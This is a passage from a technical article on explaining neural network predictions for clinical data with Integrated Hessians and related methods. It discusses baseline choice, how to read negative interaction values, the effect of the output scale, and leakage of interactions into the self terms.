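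They demonstrated this with a function of two features that equals $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, a method that treats all directions alike should give the average interaction, 2.5. They trained a ReLU network to reproduce the function and found that the second derivative of its SoftPlus version at the origin was almost never 2.5 over a wide range of $\beta$.

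Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output instead. They replace $f(x)$ with its average over a cloud of random points around $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This average is a smooth function, so it has a Hessian. It can't be estimated by averaging the Hessians of the ReLU network at those points, since they are all zero. Torop and colleagues use an extension of Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, to get it from gradients:

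$$\text{Hessian of the smoothed } f \text{ at } x = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\nabla f(x + \delta)^\top\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the random displacement and $\nabla f$ is the gradient. The formula measures how the gradient changes with the direction of the displacement. For a single ReLU at $z = 0$, the gradient is 1 for steps to the right and 0 for steps to the left, so the average of $\delta$ times the gradient is positive even though the second derivative is zero on both sides. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $0.4/\sigma$, the curvature of the smoothed ReLU at that point.

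The method estimates the whole matrix by drawing many displacements, computing one gradient for each, multiplying each displacement by its gradient to form a table, and averaging the tables. On the four-quadrant function, it gave about 2.5 for every $\sigma$ except the smallest, where it picked up local noise in the network.

They also tested how well each method's gradient and Hessian predicted a network's output near a given image. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons, which covered three image collections, two kinds of output and three distances from the image. At the shortest distance, its error on the class score was about 20% lower than SoftPlus's for handwritten digits and more than 50% lower for small colour photographs.

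These tests concern Hessians at single points, so they don't show how much SoftPlus distorts an average along a path. Mehrotra and colleagues also found SoftPlus's interaction patterns noisy and chose a different smoothing function, but they too looked at single points.

SmoothHess doesn't replace Integrated Hessians either, because it describes a network's behaviour around one input, as in Torop and colleagues' study of lung function tests, and doesn't divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline. In principle, one could combine the two by using Stein's lemma to estimate the Hessian at each point on the path, but each point would then require many gradient calculations.

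### Which patient should be the baseline?

A black image can serve as a baseline for photographs, but patient data has no equivalent. Nobody has a blood pressure of zero, and no value of the sex variable means that sex is absent. If 0 stands for men and 1 for women, a baseline of zeros makes every patient's explanation a comparison with a man.

Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines, including all zeros, the population mean, and random draws from the training data. The mean does not describe a real patient. In the heart disease data that Janizek and colleagues used, for example, the average patient is 32% female and has calcium in 0.67 major arteries. Many modellers also rescale their features so that each has a mean of zero, which makes the all-zeros baseline this same average patient.

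Interaction values depend on the choice of baseline. An interaction value is zero whenever either feature equals its baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the value's sign, as the next section explains.

Janizek and colleagues' answer, where no single baseline is natural, is Expected Hessians, which averages over many baselines drawn from the data. For two different features the formula is

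$$\Gamma^{E}_{ij}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\;t\;\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]$$

where $x'$ is a randomly chosen patient and $t$ is again the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The self term has the same extra part as before, the gradient times the distance. In practice, each of the $k$ samples uses a new baseline patient as well as a new $t$, so the average costs little more than the single-baseline version. The two distances now vary from sample to sample and have to stay inside the average.

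The result is the average of the ordinary interaction values over all the baselines. The table therefore sums to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline patients, which is a modified form of the completeness property.

Suppose the woman with calcium in the toy model is compared with a baseline population in which 40% of patients are men without calcium. Her interaction value is −0.2 against each of those men and zero against everyone else, who shares her sex, her calcium or both, so the average is −0.08. The model hasn't changed, but the value is less than half its former size because she differs from most of the baseline patients in one feature or neither. Interaction values from two studies with different baseline populations are therefore not directly comparable, even if the models are identical.

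Drawing baselines at random also adds noise. With 200 samples, the typical error of that −0.08 would be about 0.01.

### The baseline experiment

Janizek and colleagues compared four baselines on simulated data in which they knew the true interactions. The data had ten independent features, each with a mean of zero, and the outcome was a weighted sum of products of feature pairs. For each baseline, they ranked the interactions by size, scrambled the highest-ranked ones in the data, and retrained the network. A better ranking makes the error rise faster.

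The four baselines were:

- the lowest observed value of every feature
- one random point within the observed ranges
- many such random points, averaged
- many actual samples from the training data, averaged

Both averages did better than both single baselines, and averaging over the training data did best.

This supports Expected Hessians over an arbitrary single baseline, but the comparison left out the most obvious alternative, a baseline at the mean. For a product $x_1x_2$ of independent features with mean zero, the interaction value against the mean is $x_1x_2/4$. Averaging over the training data gives the same value, because the terms that involve the baseline patients average to zero. So the experiment gives no reason to think Expected Hessians would do better than a mean baseline on data of this kind. It also didn't include correlated or yes/no features, which are common in clinical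 data.

Expected Hessians also requires choosing which people to average over. The training data are the default, but healthy people or patients of a similar age are a more useful comparison for some purposes. A cardiologist who wants to know why a patient's risk is higher than that of other people the same age should use those people as the baselines.

### Patients who could not exist

Both methods compute derivatives at points between the baseline and the patient, whichever baseline they use. When sex is a feature, these points represent people who are partly male and partly female. The weighting peaks 37% of the way along the path, so in the toy model the most heavily weighted point represents a person who is 37% female and has 37% of a yes/no finding.

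The same happens with categories. Modellers usually use one-hot encoding, which turns a feature such as type of chest pain into several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1 for each patient. On the path from a baseline patient with one type of pain to a patient with another, the columns for those two types take fractional values. Only five of the 13 features in the heart disease data are continuous measurements. The rest are categories, yes/no findings and a count of arteries.

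A network can give an output for such inputs, but no training example constrains that output. If we change the interaction term in the toy model from $-0.8cw$ to $-0.8cw^3$, the two models still agree on every possible patient, because $w$ is always 0 or 1 and so $w^3 = w$. But the interaction value for a woman with calcium changes from −0.2 to −0.15. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because it applies only to models that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones.

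The mixed difference is −0.8 for both models because it uses only the four real combinations of calcium and sex. This makes it worth computing alongside the interaction value for a pair of yes/no features. It needs four predictions, but the other features must be fixed at some value, and some of the four combinations may be unrealistic given those values.

If chest pain type is split into one-hot columns, a researcher can add up the columns' interaction values with age to get a single value for the two features. Janizek and colleagues do something similar for language models, where each word enters the network as a long list of numbers. They compute interaction values for the individual numbers and sum them to get one value per pair of words.

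Continuous features can produce unlikely patients too, because the straight line can pass through combinations of measurements that rarely occur together. Other points on the line may be realistic, such as an ordinary teenager halfway between a small child and a tall adult. Sarpong and Commey describe alternatives to the straight line for ordinary attributions, including paths kept close to realistic inputs by a generative model trained to imitate the data. The results that single out the straight line would not apply to such a path, and the explanation would depend on a second model as well as the one being examined.

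### Available software

Janizek and colleagues published their code as a Python package called path_explain, written for TensorFlow 2.0. The current version is 0.0.7, according to the *Path Explain* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The package has no formal documentation of its functions, but the page includes a short example of Expected Hessians for tabular data, which uses the training set as the baselines and 200 samples per patient.

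The package appears to be dormant. The *suinleelab/path_explain* record on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, shows the last code change in January 2022 and seven open issues as of April 2025. Anyone using the package with current versions of TensorFlow will probably need to make some repairs.

Writing the method from scratch is a realistic alternative for a small clinical model, because the main neural network libraries can all compute second derivatives. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page describes Captum, a general explanation package for PyTorch that includes Integrated Gradients. Its attributions provide an independent check on the row sums from home-made code, provided both use the same single baseline and the same smoothed network.

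## What does a negative interaction value mean?

A negative interaction value means that two features together lowered the model's output relative to what the method credits to each feature alone. In the toy model of heart disease, the self terms for a woman with calcium sum to 1.1 log-odds, but the interaction value of −0.2, counted twice, lowers the total to 0.7.

A negative interaction value means that the features' combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects. It doesn't show whether the output rose or fell overall, though here it rose, or whether either feature raises or lowers the output.

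### Four patterns with the same sign

Several quite different patterns in a model produce a negative interaction value. The table gives an example of each, comparing a patient who has both features with a baseline that has neither. The middle columns show how far the output moves from its baseline value.

| Pattern | Example | First only | Second only | Both | Mixed difference | Interaction value |
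|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Exclusive or | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Weakening | Calcium and being a woman (log-odds) | +2 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Redundancy | Either of two positive tests | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Saturation | Two risk factors (probability) | +0.46 | +0.46 | +0.68 | −0.24 | −0.04 |

In the exclusive-or network that Janizek and colleagues trained, the two interaction cells of −5.48 cancel the two self terms of 5.48. A feature's self term differs from the network's output with only that feature on. In the exact formula $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, for example, one feature alone raises the output by 1, but its self term is only ½. Each feature's effect reverses direction when the other is on, so switching on the second feature raises the output if the first is off and lowers it if the first is on.

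One feature can weaken another's effect without reversing its direction, as with calcium in the toy model. It can also remove the effect entirely. VanderWeele and Knol mention genetic variants on chromosome 15 that seem to affect lung cancer risk only in smokers. If a model had learned this pattern, a non-smoker with one of these variants would get a negative interaction value when compared with a smoker without it.

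Two features are redundant when they carry the same information and the model uses it only once. Suppose a model adds 1 to its score if either of two blood tests for heart damage is positive. Once one test is positive, the other adds nothing. We can write this as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which gives self terms of ¾ each and an interaction value of −¼. Without the $-x_1x_2$ term, the model would count the same evidence twice.

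This is redundancy in the model's function, and it is easy to confuse with correlation in the data. A model that averages two blood tests has no interaction between them, so their interaction value is zero however closely the tests agree. *InstaSHAP* (2025) draws a related distinction, for methods that take correlations into account, between synergistic interactions and redundant ones, which come from correlated inputs. It warns that a single score can mix the two. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) gives each pair of features three scores, for synergy, redundancy and independence, which sum to 1. A negative interaction value doesn't show whether two clinical measurements overlap in the data, so checking that requires a tool of this kind.

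Saturation occurs when the output is already near its limit. In the last row of the table, each risk factor alone raises the probability of disease from 27% to 73%. The second can't add another 46 percentage points to 73%, so both together raise the probability only to 95%.

The sign reverses when the model's output is near its floor. Janizek and colleagues gave their film-review model increasingly harsh phrases, from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Every adjective interacted negatively with "movie", as expected, but the adjectives interacted positively with each other. The model was already 99.81% confident that the first phrase was negative, and three more adjectives raised this only to 99.84%. The attributions have to sum to nearly the same total in both cases, so each adjective gets a smaller negative share when there are more of them. The positive interactions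 account for the difference.

The network's output itself had flattened out, so this is not only because probabilities stop at 100%. Converting the confidences to log-odds, which have no limit, gives about −6.3 for the first phrase and −6.4 for the last.

Two features that each raise the output tend to have a negative interaction value when the output is near its ceiling, and two that each lower it tend to have a positive one near its floor. For example, "terrible" and "awful" can have a positive interaction in a sentiment model even when together they lower the score.

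### Telling the patterns apart

The sign doesn't show which pattern is responsible, and even the method's designers sometimes can't tell. In the review "this is a good script, good dialogue, funny even for adults", the words "a" and "good" have a negative interaction value. Janizek and colleagues suggest the cause could be saturation, an interaction among more than two words, or an odd pattern the model learned.

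In the Integrated Hessians paper's heart disease network, ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that exercise can cause, has less effect on the network's prediction when many of a patient's coronary arteries contain calcium. The paper suggests this is probably because the number of these arteries becomes the main driver of risk. The negative interaction could therefore reflect weakening, redundancy or saturation.

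Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, shows that the size of the value doesn't help either. Take two features that are each high half the time, independently, and compare two models:

- The first model outputs 1 if either feature is high, and the patient has both. Each feature makes the other unnecessary.
- The second model outputs 1 only if both features are high, and the patient has only the first. The missing second feature switches the first one off.

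Oh uses a Shapley interaction, which averages over the values that absent features might take. In the first case, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known and 1 when either or both are known, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. In the second case, the average output is 0.25 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only the first is known, and 0 once the second is known to be low, so the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. Expected Hessians has the same problem. If we write the two models as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, it gives −1/16 in both cases.

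To separate such cases, Oh compares three effects for each feature: its effect when added to a reference person, its effect in the actual patient, and the effect of all the patient's other features together. When a feature has a large effect on its own and a smaller one in the patient, Oh's method labels it redundant if the patient's other features make up at least half of the lost effect. Otherwise, the method labels the feature "gated", meaning switched off or weakened.

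Oh tested this on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known structure. A rule that used only the feature's own effect and the interaction value never separated redundant features from gated ones. Oh's method labelled 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated cases correctly. Similar rules applied to Shapley values worked about equally well, so standard methods can also help distinguish the two, but not from the interaction value alone.

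For a pair of yes/no features, the simplest approach is to look at the model's four predictions, as in the table above. These distinguish cancellation and weakening from redundancy and saturation, but they can't separate the last two, because in both cases the second feature adds little once the first is present. A third, unrelated risk factor can help separate them. If it also loses its effect when the first feature is present, the output is probably saturated. If it keeps its effect, the first two features are more likely to be redundant.

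Information theory uses the sign differently. There, the interaction between two features is the information they give about an outcome together, minus the information each gives separately. Two features with overlapping information have a negative interaction. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* uses exclusive-or as its example of a positive interaction. If each feature is equally likely to be on or off, neither alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it completely. The same function has a negative interaction value under Integrated Hessians, because that method measures how high the output is, not how much information the features give about it.

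### How the baseline changes the sign

An interaction value is the product of the patient's difference from the baseline in the first feature, the difference in the second feature, and the weighted average of the mixed partial derivative along the path. Its sign therefore depends on the signs of all three factors, and only the third factor depends on the model.

In the toy model, the mixed partial derivative is negative everywhere. A woman with calcium differs from a calcium-free man by +1 in both features, so her interaction value is also negative (−0.2). A man with calcium differs from a calcium-free woman by +1 in calcium and −1 in sex, so his interaction value is positive (+0.2).

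The value is positive when the woman is the baseline. In this model, adding calcium raises her log-odds by 1.2, and changing her sex to male raises them by 0.5, for a total of 1.7. Making both changes together raises them by 2.5, because calcium has a larger effect in men. The interaction is positive because of this extra 0.8. "Calcium matters less in women" and "calcium matters more in men" describe the same model, and the baseline determines which of them the sign reflects.

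With many baselines, the interaction value is an average over them. Suppose 68% of the baseline patients are men and 59% have no calcium, the proportions in the heart disease data that Janizek and colleagues used. Suppose also, for simplicity, that sex and calcium are independent. As before, only baseline patients who differ in both features contribute to the interaction value.

| Patient | Baseline patients who differ in both | Their share | Value against each | Average value |
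|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with calcium | Men without calcium | 40% | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Man with calcium | Women without calcium | 19% | +0.2 | +0.04 |
| Woman without calcium | Men with calcium | 28% | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| Man without calcium | Women with calcium | 13% | −0.2 | −0.03 |

All four values come from the same negative coefficient. If the patients being explained have the same mix of sex and calcium as the baseline, 47% of them get a positive value and the average over all of them is exactly zero. A researcher who averaged the signed values over the whole dataset would conclude that the model has no interaction between calcium and sex, so it is better to plot the values separately for each group of patients.

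Oh gives the general rule. For a term $c\,x_ix_j$ and independent features with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, the average mixed difference is

$$c\,(x_i - \mu_i)(x_j - \mu_j)$$

and the Expected Hessians value is a quarter of this. The sign changes whenever a patient crosses the mean of either feature. If the features are correlated among the baseline patients, their covariance is added to the product of the two brackets, which shifts every patient's value by the same amount.

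A model fitted to real medical insurance data shows the same behaviour with a continuous feature. Oh found that smoking had a large effect of its own on predicted charges, and that the interaction effect had opposite signs for smokers with a body mass index above and below 30.

Ordinary attributions can also change sign with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the Integrated Gradients attributions of most features changed sign when the baseline was switched from all zeros to the mean.

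How the features are coded matters less. If we replace "woman = 1" with "man = 1" in the toy model, the coefficient on the product changes from −0.8 to +0.8, which can confuse readers of a regression table. The interaction value stays the same because the difference in sex from the baseline also changes sign. This holds only if the baseline is still the same person. A baseline of all zeros would now be a woman without calcium, not a man, and the woman with calcium would get a value of zero.

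Reversing the direction of the output reverses the sign of every interaction. If a network has one output for "disease" and another for "no disease", an interaction that is negative in the log-odds of "disease" is positive in the log-odds of "no disease".

### How the output scale changes the sign

Consider a model with two risk factors that simply add up on the log-odds scale:

$$\text{log-odds} = -1 + 2a + 2b$$

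The model has no product term, so its log-odds interaction value is zero for any baseline. Converted to probabilities, its predictions are 27% with neither risk factor, 73% with either one and 95% with both. The mixed difference is 0.95 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.27 = −0.24, and the Integrated Hessians value is about −0.04.

If the −1 is changed to −4, as if the same risk factors occurred in a healthier population, the probabilities become 1.8%, 12%, 12% and 50%. The mixed difference is now +0.28 and the interaction value is about +0.06. The risk factors have the same effects on the log-odds as before, but their interaction in probability has changed sign.

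Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give a formula that explains this. For a logistic model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on the two features and $\beta_{12}$ on their product, the mixed partial derivative of the probability $p$ is

$$\beta_{12}\,p(1-p) + (\beta_1 + \beta_{12}x_2)(\beta_2 + \beta_{12}x_1)\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

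The first part has the same sign as the product coefficient. The second part comes from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. If both features raise the log-odds, the second part is positive when $p$ is below 50%, where the curve steepens, and negative when $p$ is above 50%, where the curve flattens. Most of the path from baseline to patient lies above 50% in the model with an intercept of −1, while the whole path lies below 50% in the model with an intercept of −4.

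If the intercept is −2, the two halves of the path cancel and the mixed difference is zero. The Integrated Hessians value is still about +0.02, because the method gives more weight to the half nearer the baseline. When the curvature changes sign along the path, the sign of a small interaction value can depend on this weighting.

The two parts of the formula can also have opposite signs. In the toy model of calcium and sex, suppose a patient's other risk factors raise the intercept from −1 to 2. Calcium then raises a man's risk from 88% to 98% and a woman's from 82% to 94%. The increase is 10 percentage points for the man and 12 for the woman, so the interaction in probability is slightly positive, even though the coefficient is still −0.8. For patients at ordinary risk, the interaction is −0.22. A single model can therefore have positive interactions in probability for some patients and negative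 ones for others, even when their baseline values of calcium and sex are the same.

Economists made this mistake for decades. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that the interaction effect on the probability can have the opposite sign to the interaction term's coefficient. Norton and colleagues reported that they reviewed 13 economics journals and found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in models of this kind, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, noted that Ai and Norton's paper was the tenth most cited economics paper published this century.

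### Additive and multiplicative interaction

Epidemiologists face the same choice of scale, and they have names for the options. Additive interaction is the mixed difference in risk. They call a positive value super-additive and a negative value sub-additive. Multiplicative interaction compares ratios instead. For risks, it is the risk ratio for both exposures together divided by the product of the two separate risk ratios:

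$$\frac{RR_{11}}{RR_{10}\,RR_{01}}$$

The subscripts show which exposures are present. A value of 1 means no interaction, and a value below 1 means a negative interaction. The logarithm of a similar measure for odds is the mixed difference in log-odds. So an interaction value concerns multiplicative interaction if it is computed on a model's log-odds, and additive interaction if it is computed on the model's probabilities.

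In VanderWeele and Knol's figures for smoking and asbestos, the multiplicative measure of interaction is 0.78 for risks and 0.80 for odds. The logarithm of 0.80 is the −0.22 given earlier, but the additive interaction in the same figures is positive.

These signs lead to different decisions. Asbestos adds about 36 lung cancer cases per 1,000 smokers and only 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so VanderWeele and Knol conclude that removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. They also conclude that using risk ratios would prioritize the wrong group, because asbestos multiplies the risk by about 6 in non-smokers and by less than 5 in smokers. Someone who used a negative interaction value in log-odds to decide which patients to treat first could make the same mistake.

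A value of zero can be misleading in the same way. Oral contraceptives and a genetic mutation called factor V Leiden both raise the risk of blood clots in the veins, with almost no multiplicative interaction. The mutation still matters when deciding whether to take the pill, because women who have it start from about seven times the risk, so the same ratio causes many more additional clots.

VanderWeele and Knol also point out that if two exposures both affect an outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. Finding an interaction on some scale is therefore not very informative. They recommend reporting interaction on both scales, but researchers rarely do. In a review they cite of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% assessed interaction and only one study reported an additive measure. They attribute this to convenience, because standard software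 for logistic regression produces the multiplicative measure automatically.

A correct medical model can appear to contradict the literature if a researcher compares interactions on different scales. A published interaction from a logistic regression is usually multiplicative, so it corresponds to the model's interaction value for log-odds. A finding that a treatment prevents more deaths per thousand in one group than in another is additive, so it corresponds to the interaction value for probability.

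Researchers differ on whether the coefficient in a logistic regression should be called an interaction effect. Norton and colleagues reserve the term for the effect on the probability. VanderWeele and Knol consider the coefficient an important and useful measure, and recommend reporting additive interaction as well. Both groups use the same mathematics, and both want to prevent people from computing an interaction on one scale and describing it on the other.

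Some interactions keep their sign on every scale. If a feature raises the output for one group and lowers it for another, it still does so after log-odds are converted to probabilities, so the mixed difference keeps its sign. Epidemiologists call this a qualitative or crossover interaction. VanderWeele and Knol describe a trial of two breast cancer treatments, only one of which included tamoxifen. Among patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, more of those given the treatment without tamoxifen were free of disease after three years. In every other group, more of those given tamoxifen were free of disease. A model that had learned this pattern would show it in both log-odds and probabilities, which would be a much stronger finding than a negative value on one scale.

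### Putting a negative value into words

A correct description specifies the patient, the baseline and the output. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes all of these, as well as whether the output is a probability or a log-odds score. The description should also make clear whether the number is one interaction value or the pair total. For the toy model, one could write, "Compared with a man without calcium, the method assigns −0.4 log-odds to the combination of calcium and female sex in this patient."

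That sentence is accurate, but most clinicians would find it hard to use. It helps to give the model's four predictions as well:

| | No calcium | Calcium |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 27% | 73% |
| Woman | 18% | 43% |

Calcium raises the predicted risk for both sexes, but less for women, on either scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend this kind of layout for studies of patients, either showing all four risks or comparing all four groups with a single reference group. Separate comparisons for men and women would show that calcium has a smaller effect in women, but not that a woman with calcium is at lower risk than a man with calcium.

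The −0.4 means only that the woman with calcium has a lower predicted risk than the self terms alone would imply. A negative value is often misread as a sign that the combination is protective, but the table shows her predicted risk is 43%, compared with 27% for the baseline man and 18% for a woman without calcium.

An interaction value can be negative whether or not either feature lowers the risk. In this model, being a woman lowers the risk and calcium doesn't, but they share one interaction value. In the example of the two blood tests, neither feature lowers the score for anyone, and the value is still negative. In the exclusive-or network, adding a second feature does lower the output. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the predictions.

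It is also wrong to treat the value as a causal effect. Sarpong and Commey list published claims that do this, such as that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. This is often false even for the model, where it is easy to check by changing the input. Making such a claim about patients requires evidence from outside the model.

A causal claim about an interaction can mean either that a treatment's effect differs between groups or that the characteristic defining those groups itself changes the effect. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug whose effect differs by hair colour. If researchers assign the drug at random, they can establish that it works better for people with one hair colour, which would help in deciding whom to treat. This wouldn't show that hair colour is responsible, because the cause could be a gene associated with it. In that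 case, dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change how well the drug works. To show that a factor such as hair colour itself alters the drug's effect, researchers would also have to rule out other explanations for the link between that factor and the outcome.

A negative interaction value between calcium and sex does not by itself show whether calcium affects men and women differently. The model may have learned the interaction from a real difference in calcium's effect, or from another difference between the men and women in its training data, such as their age or why their doctors referred them for testing.

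## How faithfully do Integrated Hessians report a model's interactions?

It only makes sense to ask where an interaction came from if the model contains it. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. A faithful explanation can still be implausible, meaning that it disagrees with what experts believe, because a network may work in ways that no cardiologist would expect. Testing faithfulness requires a model with known interactions, so most of the evidence comes from simulated data and invented functions.

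### Tests with known interactions

Janizek and colleagues compared Integrated Hessians with other methods on the same kind of simulated data as in their baseline experiment, with ten independent features and an outcome made up of 20 weighted terms, each involving a different pair of features. Each of the five versions of the data used one type of term, which was the product of the two features, their maximum, their minimum, the cosine of their sum, or the hyperbolic tangent of their sum (an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1). A three-layer network explained over 99% of the variation in the outcome, so it had probably learned a close copy of the true function.

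A common way to test ordinary attributions is to delete the top-ranked features, retrain the model and see how much worse it predicts, but this doesn't work for interactions. In $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_3x_4$, for example, only $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact, but deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ hurts predictions more. Janizek and colleagues therefore kept the features unchanged and altered the simulated outcome, multiplying the highest-ranked pair's term by random noise in each case. They retrained the network five times at each step. As in the ordinary test, a better ranking makes the error rise faster.

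For all five kinds of term, the error rose faster with Integrated Hessians than with any of four heuristic methods: Neural Interaction Detection, the Hessian at the data point alone, contextual decomposition, and ArchDetect (discussed below). Two methods based on Shapley values, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index, did about as well as Integrated Hessians.

Integrated Hessians may outperform the heuristic methods partly because the methods measure interactions in different units. For a term $c\,x_1x_2$, the Hessian at the data point is $c$, whatever the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The ArchDetect formula that Janizek and colleagues print also divides out the distances from the baseline, which leaves $c^2$. But the amount of noise added in the test depends on the size of the whole term, so the test favours a method that accounts for those distances. A clinician would also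 want a method that does this, since it shows what the interaction did for a particular patient. Still, the result doesn't show that the other methods fail to detect interactions.

The test also checks only the order of the interactions. A method that halved every value, or reversed every sign, would get the same score. And because every term involves a pair, the test can't show whether a method separates interactions from the features' own effects. For example, the maximum of two numbers is

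$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{2}$$

The first half is additive and only the second half is an interaction, but the noise disrupts both. The simulations also lack correlated features, three-way interactions and separate main effects, all of which clinical data are likely to have.

A rival team, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, did include main effects in a test. Their paper, *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, used a function of 40 features that contained many products and a separate effect for every feature. Integrated Hessians ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. The function's second derivatives are constant, which made the test easy, and four of the five other methods also got a perfect score. The team's other three functions used logical conditions, so their outputs jumped between values and Integrated Hessians could not be applied.

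Janizek and colleagues also ran two randomization checks that other researchers had proposed for attributions. They trained a network on five features whose ten pairwise products made up the outcome, then computed interaction values for that network, for one with random weights, and for one trained on shuffled outcomes. The rank correlation with the original network's values was 0 in both cases. This rules out a method that produces much the same values whatever the model has learned, as some attribution methods for images do, but the checks would not detect a method that reports half of every interaction.

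### The pulsar data

Pulsars are rotating stars whose radio beams sweep past the Earth. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on eight summary statistics to distinguish 1,639 pulsar signals from 16,259 signals caused by radio interference. It classified 98% of the test signals correctly but missed 14% of the pulsars.

One statistic, the kurtosis of the pulse profile, separates most of the signals by itself. When it is between about 0 and 2, the two groups overlap, and a second statistic helps to tell them apart. This is the standard deviation of a curve that shows how the signal changes as astronomers correct for the delay of its lower frequencies. Where the groups overlap, signals with a standard deviation below 40 are mostly interference. The interaction values between the two statistics were most positive for signals in that range with a high standard deviation, which matches the pattern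 in the training data.

Unlike the simulations, this example uses real measurements, but it tests the network and the explanation together. If the network had not learned the pattern, the comparison would have failed even with a faithful explanation. The agreement is also a visual match for one pair of features, chosen because the pattern was easy to see. It gives some support to both the network and the method, but it does not show how accurate the interaction values are.

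### Leakage into the self terms

The main theoretical criticism is that Integrated Hessians credits part of a true interaction to the individual features. This is called leakage. The rule given earlier for dividing a product of two powers also covers longer products. For $x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}\cdots x_n^{m_n}$ with a baseline of zeros, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the pair total for features $i$ and $j$ is this share of the product's value:

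$$\frac{2m_im_j}{(m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_n)^2}$$

Each self term gets $m_i^2$ divided by the same denominator. The table shows the results for four functions of two features. Each function is zero unless both features are present, so neither feature has an effect alone.

| Function | Pair total | Self term of $x_1$ | Self term of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| $x_1x_2^2$ | 44% | 11% | 44% |
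| $x_1^3x_2$ | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| $x_1^{100}x_2$ | 2% | 98% | 0.01% |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the last function to show a strength of gradient-based methods. At (2, 2), its value is $2^{101}$, and the Shapley value gives half of that to each feature. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to $x_1$, which they consider much fairer. But applying Integrated Gradients twice makes the interaction almost disappear, because of the same sensitivity to exponents. Someone who saw only the 98% and the 2% would think $x_1$ had a large effect on its own.

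For a product of two features, the pair total is at most half of the interaction. The exact share depends on the exponents, and a neural network behaves like a sum of many such products with different exponents, so no single correction factor, such as doubling the pair total, recovers the full interaction.

### A case where the sign is wrong

Because different terms leak by different amounts, a pair total can even have the opposite sign to the mixed difference. Consider

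$$f = x_1x_2 - 1.2\,x_1^3x_2$$

with a baseline of (0, 0) and a patient at (1, 1). The output is 0 at the baseline, 0 with either feature alone, and −0.2 with both. The mixed difference is therefore −0.2, and the two features lower the output only in combination.

Integrated Hessians gives the pair half of the first term and three-eighths of the second:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 1.2 \times \tfrac{3}{8} = 0.5 - 0.45 = +0.05$$

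The self terms are −0.425 and +0.175, so the table adds up correctly to −0.2. A completeness check would find nothing wrong.

The sign changes because the mixed partial derivative is $1 - 3.6x_1^2$, which is positive until $x_1$ reaches about 0.53 and negative after that. Integrated Hessians gives the most weight to points about 37% of the way along the path, where the derivative is still positive. The mixed difference weights all values of $x_1$ equally, so the larger negative values near the patient outweigh the positive ones.

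If $x_1$ is a continuous measurement, the positive value reflects how the model treats patients with moderate values of $x_1$, for whom the combination raises the output. At $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, for example, the output is +0.35. The positive value is still misleading for the patient at (1, 1). If $x_1$ is a yes/no feature, no patient has an intermediate value, and −0.2 is the only sensible answer.

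The discrepancy can be much larger than this. For $x_1x_2 - 2x_1^9x_2$, the mixed difference is −1 and the pair total is +0.14. Such a sharp bend may be rare in a trained network, but the training data don't rule one out between the two values of a yes/no feature. This is another reason to compute the mixed difference as well.

### Three-way interactions appear in every pair

Leakage also affects interactions among three or more features. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Hessians puts 1/9 in each of the nine cells of its table. Each pair's total is 2/9, although no two of the features have a joint effect when the third is absent.

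The table can't distinguish this from a model that has only pairwise interactions. The following function gives exactly the same nine cells:

$$g = \tfrac{4}{9}(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) - \tfrac{1}{9}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

Both models output 1 when all three features are present. With only two present, the product outputs 0 and $g$ outputs 2/9.

Suppose a heart disease model reduces the effect of calcium in women, but only in women over 60. If the three features are coded as yes/no and the model contains their product, the table for a woman over 60 with calcium will show an interaction between each pair of features. A reader who looked only at calcium and sex would miss the restriction to older women. Computing the mixed difference for calcium and sex separately for each age group would reveal it.

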